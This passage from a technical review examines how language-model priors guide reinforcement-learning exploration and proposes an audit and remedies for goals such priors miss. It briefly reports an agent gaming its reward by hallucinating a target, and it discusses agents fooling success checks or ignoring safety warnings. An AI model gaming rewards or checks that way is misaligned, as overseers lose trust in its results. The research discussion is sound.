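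Changing the prompt solved the problem completely, so GPT-3 could judge correctly once it had the right information about the agent. But the researchers had to know what information was missing. They had an oracle that showed them something was wrong, and a designer in a new environment usually won't have one. An agent can differ from people in many other ways, such as forgetting a skill after a short break or failing to recognise an object from a different angle. People rarely need to practise retaining skills over short breaks or recognising objects from new angles, so a language model may not suggest it.

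### Repetition

In one of Du and colleagues' later tasks, "deforestation", the agent had to chop four trees in a row. They expected ELLM to discourage this in pretraining because it rewards a goal only once per episode, so chopping four trees earns no more than chopping one. This problem comes from the once-per-episode rule rather than the language model's suggestions, though dropping the rule would do more harm.

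Repetition is useful when a later task depends on doing something reliably. An agent that can chop a tree in 80% of attempts will chop four in a row only 41% of the time. If practice raises its success rate to 95%, it will chop four in a row 81% of the time. OMNI discourages this practice too, by marking repeats as boring and by giving little weight to progress on tasks the agent already does well.

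This did little harm in OMNI's main experiment, but the experiment with 64 pieces of wood showed that an agent with a large target may need practice with the amounts in between. A designer should look for repeats that lead to something new, such as a quantity that another goal requires.

### Steps that look like the wrong direction

Some useful steps seem to lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that measuring progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. They work with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidates, keep the ones that score best, and repeat.

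Their best-known example is a simulated robot in a maze with a dead end just short of the goal. If the algorithm scores each version of the robot by how close it gets to the goal, the robots tend to get stuck in the dead end. Suppose the dead end is two metres from the goal, but the only open route leads to a point 20 metres from the goal before it turns back. The algorithm discards every robot that starts along this route because it scores worse than one that stays put.

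Lehman and Stanley's alternative, called novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. Once several robots have ended up in the dead end, going there again earns little reward, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze. It reaches the goal significantly more often.

The maze example isn't a reason to replace the human-interest prior with novelty, because a maze has only so many places to go, while a house has millions of furniture arrangements. It does show that a search guided by a sensible measure of progress can reject a necessary step. A language model may make the same mistake if a designer asks it which steps look useful for a particular goal.

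Another experiment, a website called Picbreeder where people bred pictures, tested human interest directly. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) presents the site as a case study in exploring together. According to an article published by SPE, an engineering society, the site showed 15 similar images made of shapes and swirls. Visitors usually clicked on the one they found most interesting, and the site then produced variations of it. In 2007, Kenneth Stanley, who built the site with his students, was breeding a picture of an alien when it turned into a race car.

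Researchers later used pictures that visitors had discovered as targets for the same algorithm, which now kept whatever looked most like the target. It failed to reproduce them. For one picture, a skull, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had chosen them for other reasons.

Picbreeder is therefore evidence for following human interest, at least compared with aiming for a fixed target. Lehman and Stanley later co-wrote the OMNI paper, which argues that people can sense potential in something without knowing where it will lead. But visitors to Picbreeder reacted to pictures that already existed, whereas ELLM's language model has to name a goal before anything has happened. The visitors also had many different tastes. If they had all used the same model to choose pictures, they might all have clicked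 on the same ones.

The wording of the prompt may affect how many of these steps the model rules out. ELLM prompted its model for the best actions the player could take, which favours steps that look useful now. OMNI prompted its model for as many different skills as possible, which is closer to what Picbreeder's visitors were doing. Neither experiment compared the two wordings, so a designer would have to test whether the wording matters.

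### Goals that nobody has written about

A language model would probably neglect a goal that appears nowhere in its training data. It learns which phrases are probable from what people have written, so it should rarely suggest something that nobody has mentioned. But it can combine familiar words in new ways. Faldor and colleagues say they can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC's tasks resemble its training data, though they searched online and didn't find the same environments. A goal that requires a new concept may be harder to suggest than a new combination of bridges and moving platforms.

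The experiments with ELLM and OMNI don't measure how much is lost this way. Crafter copies Minecraft, which players have described in great detail, and people have written even more about kitchens and tidying up. The game with the princess tested people rather than language models.

A fair test would need a world with invented rules. For example, a seed might grow only after the agent has rung a bell near ice. The experimenter could record how often the language model suggests the necessary steps, and whether it rates them as valuable once the agent has taken them by accident. Comparing these results would show whether the model only fails to propose unfamiliar goals or also rates them poorly. Without such a test, this loss is plausible but its size is unknown.

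### Ordinary goals, unusual means

A good reply to these worries is that an agent can reach a goal that people chose in a way no person would have thought of. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, pursued a human goal without learning from human games.

A recent example comes from mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a collection of 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast way to do it.

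A person chose the problem, but the AI solved it in a way that seemed alien to an expert. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a few random checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz says the new code is neither of the two she would have expected, and she still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural one.

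The answer to a human question can also be surprising. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had the right table of answers to consult. One of the new results shows that it could, though most experts had expected that it couldn't.

These examples show that people can set a goal without determining how the AI reaches it or what it finds. But in mathematics, a program called Lean can check every step of a proof, however unfamiliar the idea is, and most environments lack such an exact check. When the check is less exact, an agent that is free to use unusual means can also cheat, as Motif's agent did by hallucinating the character it was supposed to find.

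The reply is also weaker for methods that reward small steps, because these leave the agent less freedom to choose its means. An agent rewarded only for getting a diamond can choose any means of getting it. ELLM rewards individual steps such as chopping a tree, so the agent can choose how it walks to the tree but has little incentive to take a step the language model didn't suggest. A wood pickaxe is a means of getting a diamond, but ELLM treats making one as a goal, so the language model can leave it out. Rewarding only the diamond would avoid this, but the agent would probably never find one.

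Using unusual methods also doesn't lead to unusual goals. The new proof settles Khot's question, but it doesn't show that an AI would have thought the question worth asking. Even when the goal is familiar, people may not understand the result. Moshkovitz couldn't read the paper without help from AI. This weakens the argument that exploration is easier to oversee when people recognise its goals.

### Can an archive lead beyond human taste?

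In another reply, Faldor and colleagues suggest that OMNI-EPIC's growing archive of invented tasks could let the language model judge well far outside human data, but they leave the question to future research.

The idea is plausible because many small steps can lead a long way. A new task only has to be an interesting change from a few earlier ones, and those may already be unlike anything people have described. The system also shows the language model only part of the archive when it proposes a task. Faldor and colleagues suggest that this may help creativity, just as not knowing everything others have done can help artists and scientists.

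But the same language model still has to rate each step as interesting. If one task can be reached only through another that the model always rejects, the archive will never contain either, however large it grows. This is the wood pickaxe problem again, with the model's approval as the missing prerequisite. The system also can't invent a task that depends on something the simulator can't represent.

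A designer could test whether the archive changes the model's judgement by showing the model the same new task with an early archive, a late one, and none. If the model rates the task as boring every time, the archive hasn't broadened what the model accepts in that case. If the rating changes, the designer should check that the agent learns something from the task, because a model can start to accept tasks that are merely strange.

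### An audit

A designer can look for these losses in four steps. The first three need little or no training and can show where to focus the fourth.

1. **List what the agent could achieve, without asking the language model.** In a game, the program's rules give the materials, tools and events. Elsewhere, the designer can record what happens when agents act at random or seek novelty, and ask people who know the environment what else is possible. The list should include combinations, quantities and positions as well as single actions. The designer should then run each result through the captioner. If two results that matter get the same description, the method can't reward one without the other.

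2. **Compare the list with what the language model suggests.** It is important to use situations in which each goal is possible, such as standing next to a table with wood in the inventory. If the model never suggests a goal in $n$ independent situations, the designer can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than $3/n$ of them. A thousand situations without a suggestion therefore put the rate below 0.3%. Repeated captions with stored answers count only once. For a method like OMNI, the designer should calculate how many times the agent will practise each task.

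3. **Trace what depends on each missing goal.** For every goal that the model leaves out, the designer should count the later ones that need it, as in the table for Crafter, and check whether any other task trains the same skill. A missing goal with ten others behind it deserves attention before ten missing goals that lead nowhere. This step can also reveal repeats that the model calls boring but that another goal requires.

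4. **Train a control without the prior.** Everything else should stay the same, including the number of steps. For OMNI, the control is learning progress alone. For ELLM, it could be an agent that earns a reward for any new goal. The designer should test both agents on the whole list, including everything that the language model rejected or left out.

The control also helps show whether the language model's judgement is necessary. Zhang and colleagues built a version of OMNI that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions instead of asking GPT-3 which ones were boring. This version did as well as the original when repeated tasks were the only distraction. The original did significantly better when they added combined tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", because a longer description can look new even if the agent already has both skills.

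For each goal, there are four possible results:

| Agent with the prior | Control | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | The prior hasn't ruled it out, though it may have changed how long it takes |
| Reaches the goal | Doesn't reach it | The prior helps |
| Doesn't reach it | Reaches the goal | The prior is keeping the agent from the goal |
| Doesn't reach it | Doesn't reach it | The comparison can't show whether the prior is at fault |

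Each agent needs several runs, because luck can decide whether it discovers something. Suppose three of five control runs reach a goal and none of the five runs with the prior does. If the prior made no difference, three successes in ten runs would all fall in the control group about 8% of the time. If all five control runs succeed and all five runs with the prior fail, the corresponding probability is much lower, at 1 in 252.

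The last row of the table will be common for difficult goals. In Crafter, agents without a prior don't come close to collecting a diamond, so comparing against them can't show whether a prior keeps an agent from finding one. The designer can instead give both agents the missing step. If they start with a wood pickaxe and the agent with the prior now collects stone and iron, the missing suggestion probably held it back. If it still fails, the designer should check the later suggestions and whether the agent can learn those skills even with a direct reward.

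## Loosening the prior without losing its benefits

A designer who finds that a goal is missing can loosen the human-interest prior instead of removing it. The best way to loosen it depends on why the goal is missing. The table lists six remedies, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Why the agent misses the goal | Remedy | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| The method hardly ever samples it | Reserve some practice for random goals or novelty | Wasted practice |
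| The language model lacks facts about the learner | Put those facts in the prompt | The designer has to know which facts matter |
| The model's advice is sometimes wrong | Let the agent ignore it | Many queries |
| The advice doesn't fit this environment | Correct it from the agent's results | More training, and a weaker link to human taste |
| The model misjudges what people find interesting | Retrain it on people's ratings | People's time |
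| People would overlook the goal too | Search where people rarely look | Results that are harder to judge and to keep safe |

### Reserving some practice

The simplest remedy is to draw some goals at random, however the language model rates them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of episodes with a random goal, $M$ the number of goals on the list, and $q$ the agent's chance of success when it tries the missing goal. After $n$ episodes, the chance that the agent has succeeded at least once is

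$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon q}{M}\right)^{n}.$$

Without a reserved share, if the language model never suggests the goal, the agent never practises it and $P$ is zero. The table shows what a 5% share achieves in 10,000 episodes. A list of 260 goals matches the number of verb-noun actions in ELLM's version of Crafter, and a list of 20 might contain only the goals that an audit found missing.

| Agent's success rate when it tries the goal | Chance of at least one success, 260 goals on the list | Chance of at least one success, 20 goals on the list |
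|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 22% |

Drawing only from the missing goals helps a lot, but a goal at the end of a long chain may still be out of reach. Reserved practice works best on the first missing goal in the chain, such as the wood pickaxe, because learning it can make the later goals easier to reach.

The length of the task list matters in OMNI too. In the Crafter experiment, a particular boring task came up about four times in 67,000 draws. Spreading 5% of the draws over the whole list of more than 1,100 tasks would add only three more, because most of those draws would go to impossible tasks. Spreading the same draws over the 105 possible tasks would add about 32.

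Grouping similar goals can reduce this waste. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used a text game called Little-Zoo, in which 80% of the goals are impossible. One method in the comparison first picked one of five groups and then a goal within it. All the impossible goals were in one group, so only a fifth of the method's random draws were impossible, and the researchers credit this for its fast learning. However, the method required someone to sort the goals beforehand.

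A novelty reward needs no list, though the latest evidence for it is weak. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, tested one on a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model. In each episode, the robot earned extra reward for unfamiliar situations, about a tenth as much as for one success. On 65 tasks that it had always failed before, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with this reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. It seemed to retain its old skills better with the reward, with 75 successes in 100 compared with 66, but the difference could be chance ($p=0.12$), and each version was trained only once. Yardımcı also cites *Prompt Driven Exploration*, in which a novelty bonus led to 10.5% success on hard tasks, compared with 13.3% for random variation in the robot's actions.

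Unlike those two studies, SENSEI combined novelty with a language model's sense of what is interesting. Its agent explored well, perhaps because the novelty reward was largest near things the model had already rated as interesting.

The size of the novelty reward also needs care. When Yardımcı replayed stored episodes with badly chosen starting values for the novelty measure, novelty was worth more than two successes per episode. A robot trained that way could earn more by looking for new sights than by doing its job.

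In a simulator, the main drawback of this remedy is wasted practice. In a real kitchen, it could also be dangerous, since a random goal might be to put a metal pan in the microwave. A designer can remove dangerous goals from a list, but a novelty reward doesn't come with a list of goals to check.

### Telling the model about the learner

Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the agent knew no language, solved OMNI's problem with synonyms. A prompt can also describe what the agent can see and do, which tasks it has mastered, and which it has tried and failed. These details keep the model from ruling out practice that the agent needs but a human wouldn't.

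OMNI's kitchen version already lists the agent's successes and failures. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Slicing the potato may be too hard for an agent that can't pick up an apple, but the other two are sensible next steps. Zhang and colleagues expect a fuller history would help. For example, an agent that already handles delicate objects may be ready to learn to peel an egg, even though its success rate at peeling eggs is still zero.

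Related evidence comes from language models that act as agents. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) had a model write a short plan before each action. After a plan failed, a later prompt sometimes showed it to the model and told the model to find its flaws and try something different. On a set of coding problems, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with this method, it solved 73% on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best competing method. A version with a novelty reward did worse than ordinary training. The method also made the plans more random, so the improvement doesn't come from the information about failures alone.

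Telling the model facts about the person whose taste matters may have less effect. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two everyday photographs was more interesting, and told it to answer as a man or woman from North America or Africa in one of two age groups. They removed pairs where the order of the pictures changed the answer. For each of the remaining 116 pairs, GPT-4o chose the same photograph under all eight descriptions.

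This remedy takes little effort and adds little risk, because the language model still evaluates every goal. But longer prompts repeat less often, so the program can reuse fewer stored answers. More information also doesn't guarantee better results, as AdaRefiner's small gain over ELLM showed.

### Letting the agent ignore advice

ELLM rewards the agent for following suggestions, so a bad suggestion can reinforce bad behavior. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) instead add the suggestions to the agent's observations. Every few steps, a language model reads a text map of the room and recommends an action. The agent receives this recommendation as an extra input, along with a signal for whether one is available. Its reward comes only from the task, so it can learn when to follow the advice.

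They tested this in three BabyAI tasks. The table shows the final success rates, with a suggestion every five steps. The last column shows the results when a perfect planner made the suggestions.

| Task | No advice | Language model's advice | Perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

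The advice helped most in the hardest task. In the easiest, it didn't change the final result, but with it the agent reached 50% success after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million. In the door task, the language model's advice hardly helped, though perfect advice helped a lot, so the quality of the advice was what limited the improvement. When Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of the model's suggestions, 73% matched the best action.

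The benefit in the hardest task nearly disappeared when suggestions came every ten steps (18.9%), and it shrank when the agent could also read the text of its instructions (20.4%). A run of five million steps with a suggestion every five steps takes a million queries, which Jain and Grossmann consider too expensive for long training.

This remedy limits the damage from wrong advice, but it doesn't supply what the advice leaves out. If the language model never suggests making a pickaxe, the agent still has to discover that step by itself. The agent also needs a task reward to learn which advice is good, so the remedy doesn't suit an agent without a task. An agent that is free to ignore bad advice can also ignore warnings, so the designer should build safety rules into the agent's available actions rather than give them as hints.

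### Correcting the model from experience

A program can use the agent's results to choose among the language model's ideas, to retrain the model, or to estimate progress on goals the agent hasn't practised.

Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of the first. A robot arm has to put a box in a cupboard. Before training, GPT-4o lists four combinations: the arm can grip the box from the top or the side, and place it vertically or horizontally. All four sound reasonable, but an open box may spill if the robot lays it down, and the vertical position may be out of the robot's reach. During training, the robot picks option $i$ with a probability proportional to

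$$e^{\beta V_i}\,c_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the reward it expects from that option, $\beta$ sets how strongly it prefers the best one, and $c_i$ shrinks each time it picks the option, down to a minimum. The robot therefore uses what works but sometimes returns to options it has neglected. It also learns small corrections to its movements.

In most comparisons, LLM-TALE needed less practice than either a method that had a language model write the reward or one that learned from 25 demonstrations. The robot chooses only among the options GPT-4o listed, though, so it can correct a bad ranking of those options but can't try one that GPT-4o left out.

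PriorZero goes further and retrains the language model. The agent plans by imagining sequences of actions with a world model. The language model's ratings influence only the first action of each sequence,

$$P(a)=0.5\,\pi_{\text{world}}(a)+0.5\,\pi_{\text{language}}(a),$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the world model and the language model give to action $a$. Later steps in the sequence rely on the world model alone. After every 2,000 updates of the world model, the language model gets 200 updates that favour actions with better results than expected. The world model also starts training first, to avoid the collapse that came from adjusting the language model too early.

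The two models can correct each other's mistakes. In one text game, the agent kept entering a closet to the north and coming back. The world model still favoured north, but the language model favoured west, which led back to the hallway, and combining them helped break the loop. Xiong and colleagues found that later in another long game, the agent considered a wider range of actions than it did without a language model, so a prior doesn't have to narrow the search permanently. On 18 BabyAI levels, however, the average rose only from 0.79 to 0.82.

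MAGELLAN works on the choice of goals. OMNI has to test the agent on every task to measure learning progress. With 25,000 goals, even one test of each would take 25,000 episodes. In MAGELLAN, a small language model learns from the agent's recent attempts to predict its success on any goal described in words. If $C_{\text{now}}(g)$ is the current prediction for goal $g$ and $C_{\text{old}}(g)$ is the prediction of an earlier version of the model, the estimated learning progress is

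$$\big|C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{old}}(g)\big|.$$

When the agent improves on one goal, the predictions for similar goals also change, so it doesn't have to practise them all. In Little-Zoo, MAGELLAN was the only method without goal groups made by experts that reached 90% success in every category. On goals that the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, but by 0.30 for raising carnivores, the hardest category.

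MAGELLAN doesn't measure whether a goal is useful, so it wouldn't replace OMNI's model of interestingness, but it could help correct that model. If practice on a "boring" task raised the predicted success on other tasks, the program could give the boring task more weight. Gaven and colleagues didn't test this. They found that the estimates gave no guidance once the agent was no longer improving on any goal. The agent can still come across something new at that point, because it always chooses some goals at random. The random share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

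All these corrections depend on the reward or success check. If the check has a loophole, training on its results can teach the language model to recommend exploiting it. A model that has learned what earns reward in one environment also becomes a poorer guide to what people find interesting.

### Retraining the judge on people's ratings

Zhang and colleagues propose to keep correcting OMNI's model of interestingness, an approach they call open-endedness with human feedback. People would rate some of the model's decisions, the model would train on those ratings, and the process would repeat as often as necessary. The new ratings would expose tasks that exploit flaws in the model's judgments.

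No published experiment appears to have trained an exploring agent this way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it uses citations instead of ratings. It trains a language model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations, using 720,341 such pairs. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 reached without this training. On papers from 2025, which are later than the training data, the trained model's accuracy was 83.1%.

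Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. In tests, the trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's, but it is still unknown whether research based on them would have more impact. Zhang and colleagues warn about this kind of pressure, since the second model can learn which ideas the judge tends to pick.

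Ratings can correct a model's mistakes about human taste, but not the mistakes in human taste. Suppose $m$ is the model's rating of a task, $h$ is people's rating, and $v$ is how much the task would really help the agent. Then

$$m-v=(m-h)+(h-v).$$

Retraining reduces the first difference on the right and leaves the second unchanged. It can increase the total error if the model's original judgment was more accurate than people's. A model trained on the choices of people who played the game with the princess would assign a higher probability to her being the goal, and would still miss the hidden rewards.

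Simple ratings are cheap. Abdullahu and Grabner paid one cent per judgement, so five judgements on each of their 2,500 pairs of photographs would have cost $125. Disagreement between raters is a bigger problem than cost. At least four of the five people agreed on 56.3% of the pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance. A model trained on the majority's choice learns little from the remaining pairs and may lose the minority's tastes. Rating a robot's next task also takes more knowledge than choosing a photograph, and people have to keep rating as the robot reaches new tasks.

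### Searching where people rarely look

The last remedy is to steer exploration away from where human attention already goes. A well-known example comes from the information scientist Don Swanson. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil thins blood. Nobody was working in both fields, so nobody had suggested treating the disorder with fish oil until Swanson did. Experiments later supported the idea.

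Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this approach into a program. It builds a network that connects researchers with the materials and properties in their papers. If few steps separate a material from a property, researchers are likely to think of combining them. The program also estimates from the literature whether the material is likely to have the property. In simplified form, the score of a combination is

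$$(1-|\beta|)\times\text{plausibility}+\beta\times\text{distance from researchers},$$

where $\beta$ runs from −1 to 1. Negative values favour what researchers are likely to try next, zero uses plausibility alone, and positive values favour what they are likely to miss.

Using mostly literature from before 2001, the program proposed 50 materials or drugs for each property at each setting of $\beta$. As $\beta$ rose, researchers took longer to make the same discoveries, or didn't make them in the period studied. The quality of the proposals held up until $\beta$ was about 0.4, well above the point where researchers became less likely to find them. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. Before quality declined, the average proposal scored higher than researchers' published discoveries.

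These quality scores come from physical theory and protein databases, not laboratory tests of the proposals, and were available for only about 45% of the properties. They still suggest that a modest push away from human attention can improve results, while a strong one produces nonsense.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring ideas, then trained one model to estimate which ideas fit together and another to estimate which combinations existing groups of researchers could come up with. As a test, they built a version from papers published before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of 1.14 million possible combinations of three ideas. Here $\beta$ is the weight on avoiding what researchers are likely to propose.

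| Weight on avoiding researchers | Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers | Of these, entirely new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A random selection would include about 21 of these combinations, 12 of them entirely new. This test counts only ideas that researchers reached within a year, so it provides little evidence about those they would have missed for decades.

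Artiles and colleagues asked ten people with postgraduate degrees to rate a small sample of the remaining ideas. Ideas from their method and from Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 4.03 for overall quality, while random combinations scored 3.75. The difference in variety was larger. By one measure, 300 ideas from their method amounted to about 225 distinct ones, compared with 57 for Claude when it produced each idea separately and 198 when it could see its earlier ideas.

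A later step can undo efforts to avoid familiar ideas. The researchers gave ten ideas from each method to an automated system that refined them and ran experiments. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of its final reports were. None of the reports from the researchers' own method drifted towards interpretability. A designer should check what the agent ends up practising as well as what the program proposes.

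An exploring agent could use learning progress in place of plausibility, and could use the language model's probability of suggesting a goal to estimate how likely people are to think of it. The agent would favour goals with high learning progress and a low probability. This is untested, and it would need a way to estimate learning progress on goals the agent has never tried.

The biggest drawback of loosening the prior is the risk to safety. Artiles and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish combinations that people have overlooked from those they avoid for ethical or safety reasons. They apply it only to fields where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and they recommend checking the results before release.

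Loosening the prior may also make an agent's discoveries less useful. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes "cultural alien" ideas, which are unfamiliar but understandable to scientists, from "cognitive alien" ideas, which no scientist could understand or represent. Sourati and Evans's proposals are of the first kind. An agent that pursued the second kind might find something valuable that nobody could use or oversee.

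### When to keep the prior tight

The prior should stay tight where one bad experiment can cause lasting harm, such as when a robot works near people or handles chemicals. In those cases, the designer can loosen it in a simulator first and transfer only the skills that people have checked. The prior should also stay tight if the success check is easy to fool, because a freer search is more likely to find a way to fool it.

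Loosening the prior also helps little when human taste defines success. A robot that tidies a house for its owner gains little from trying arrangements the owner would never want. Retraining it on the owner's choices would help more than giving it random goals.

In a short training run, the early speed of a tight prior may matter more than late discoveries. In a longer run, the designer can start with a tight prior and reserve more practice for other goals when the agent stops learning new tasks. MAGELLAN instead reduces the share of goals it chooses at random over time. But it starts without any estimates, while an agent with a language model has guidance from the first episode.

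Whichever remedy the designer chooses, the program should record where each practised goal came from. If none of the useful skills came from the reserved share of practice after several runs, the designer can give that share back to goals the language model suggests.
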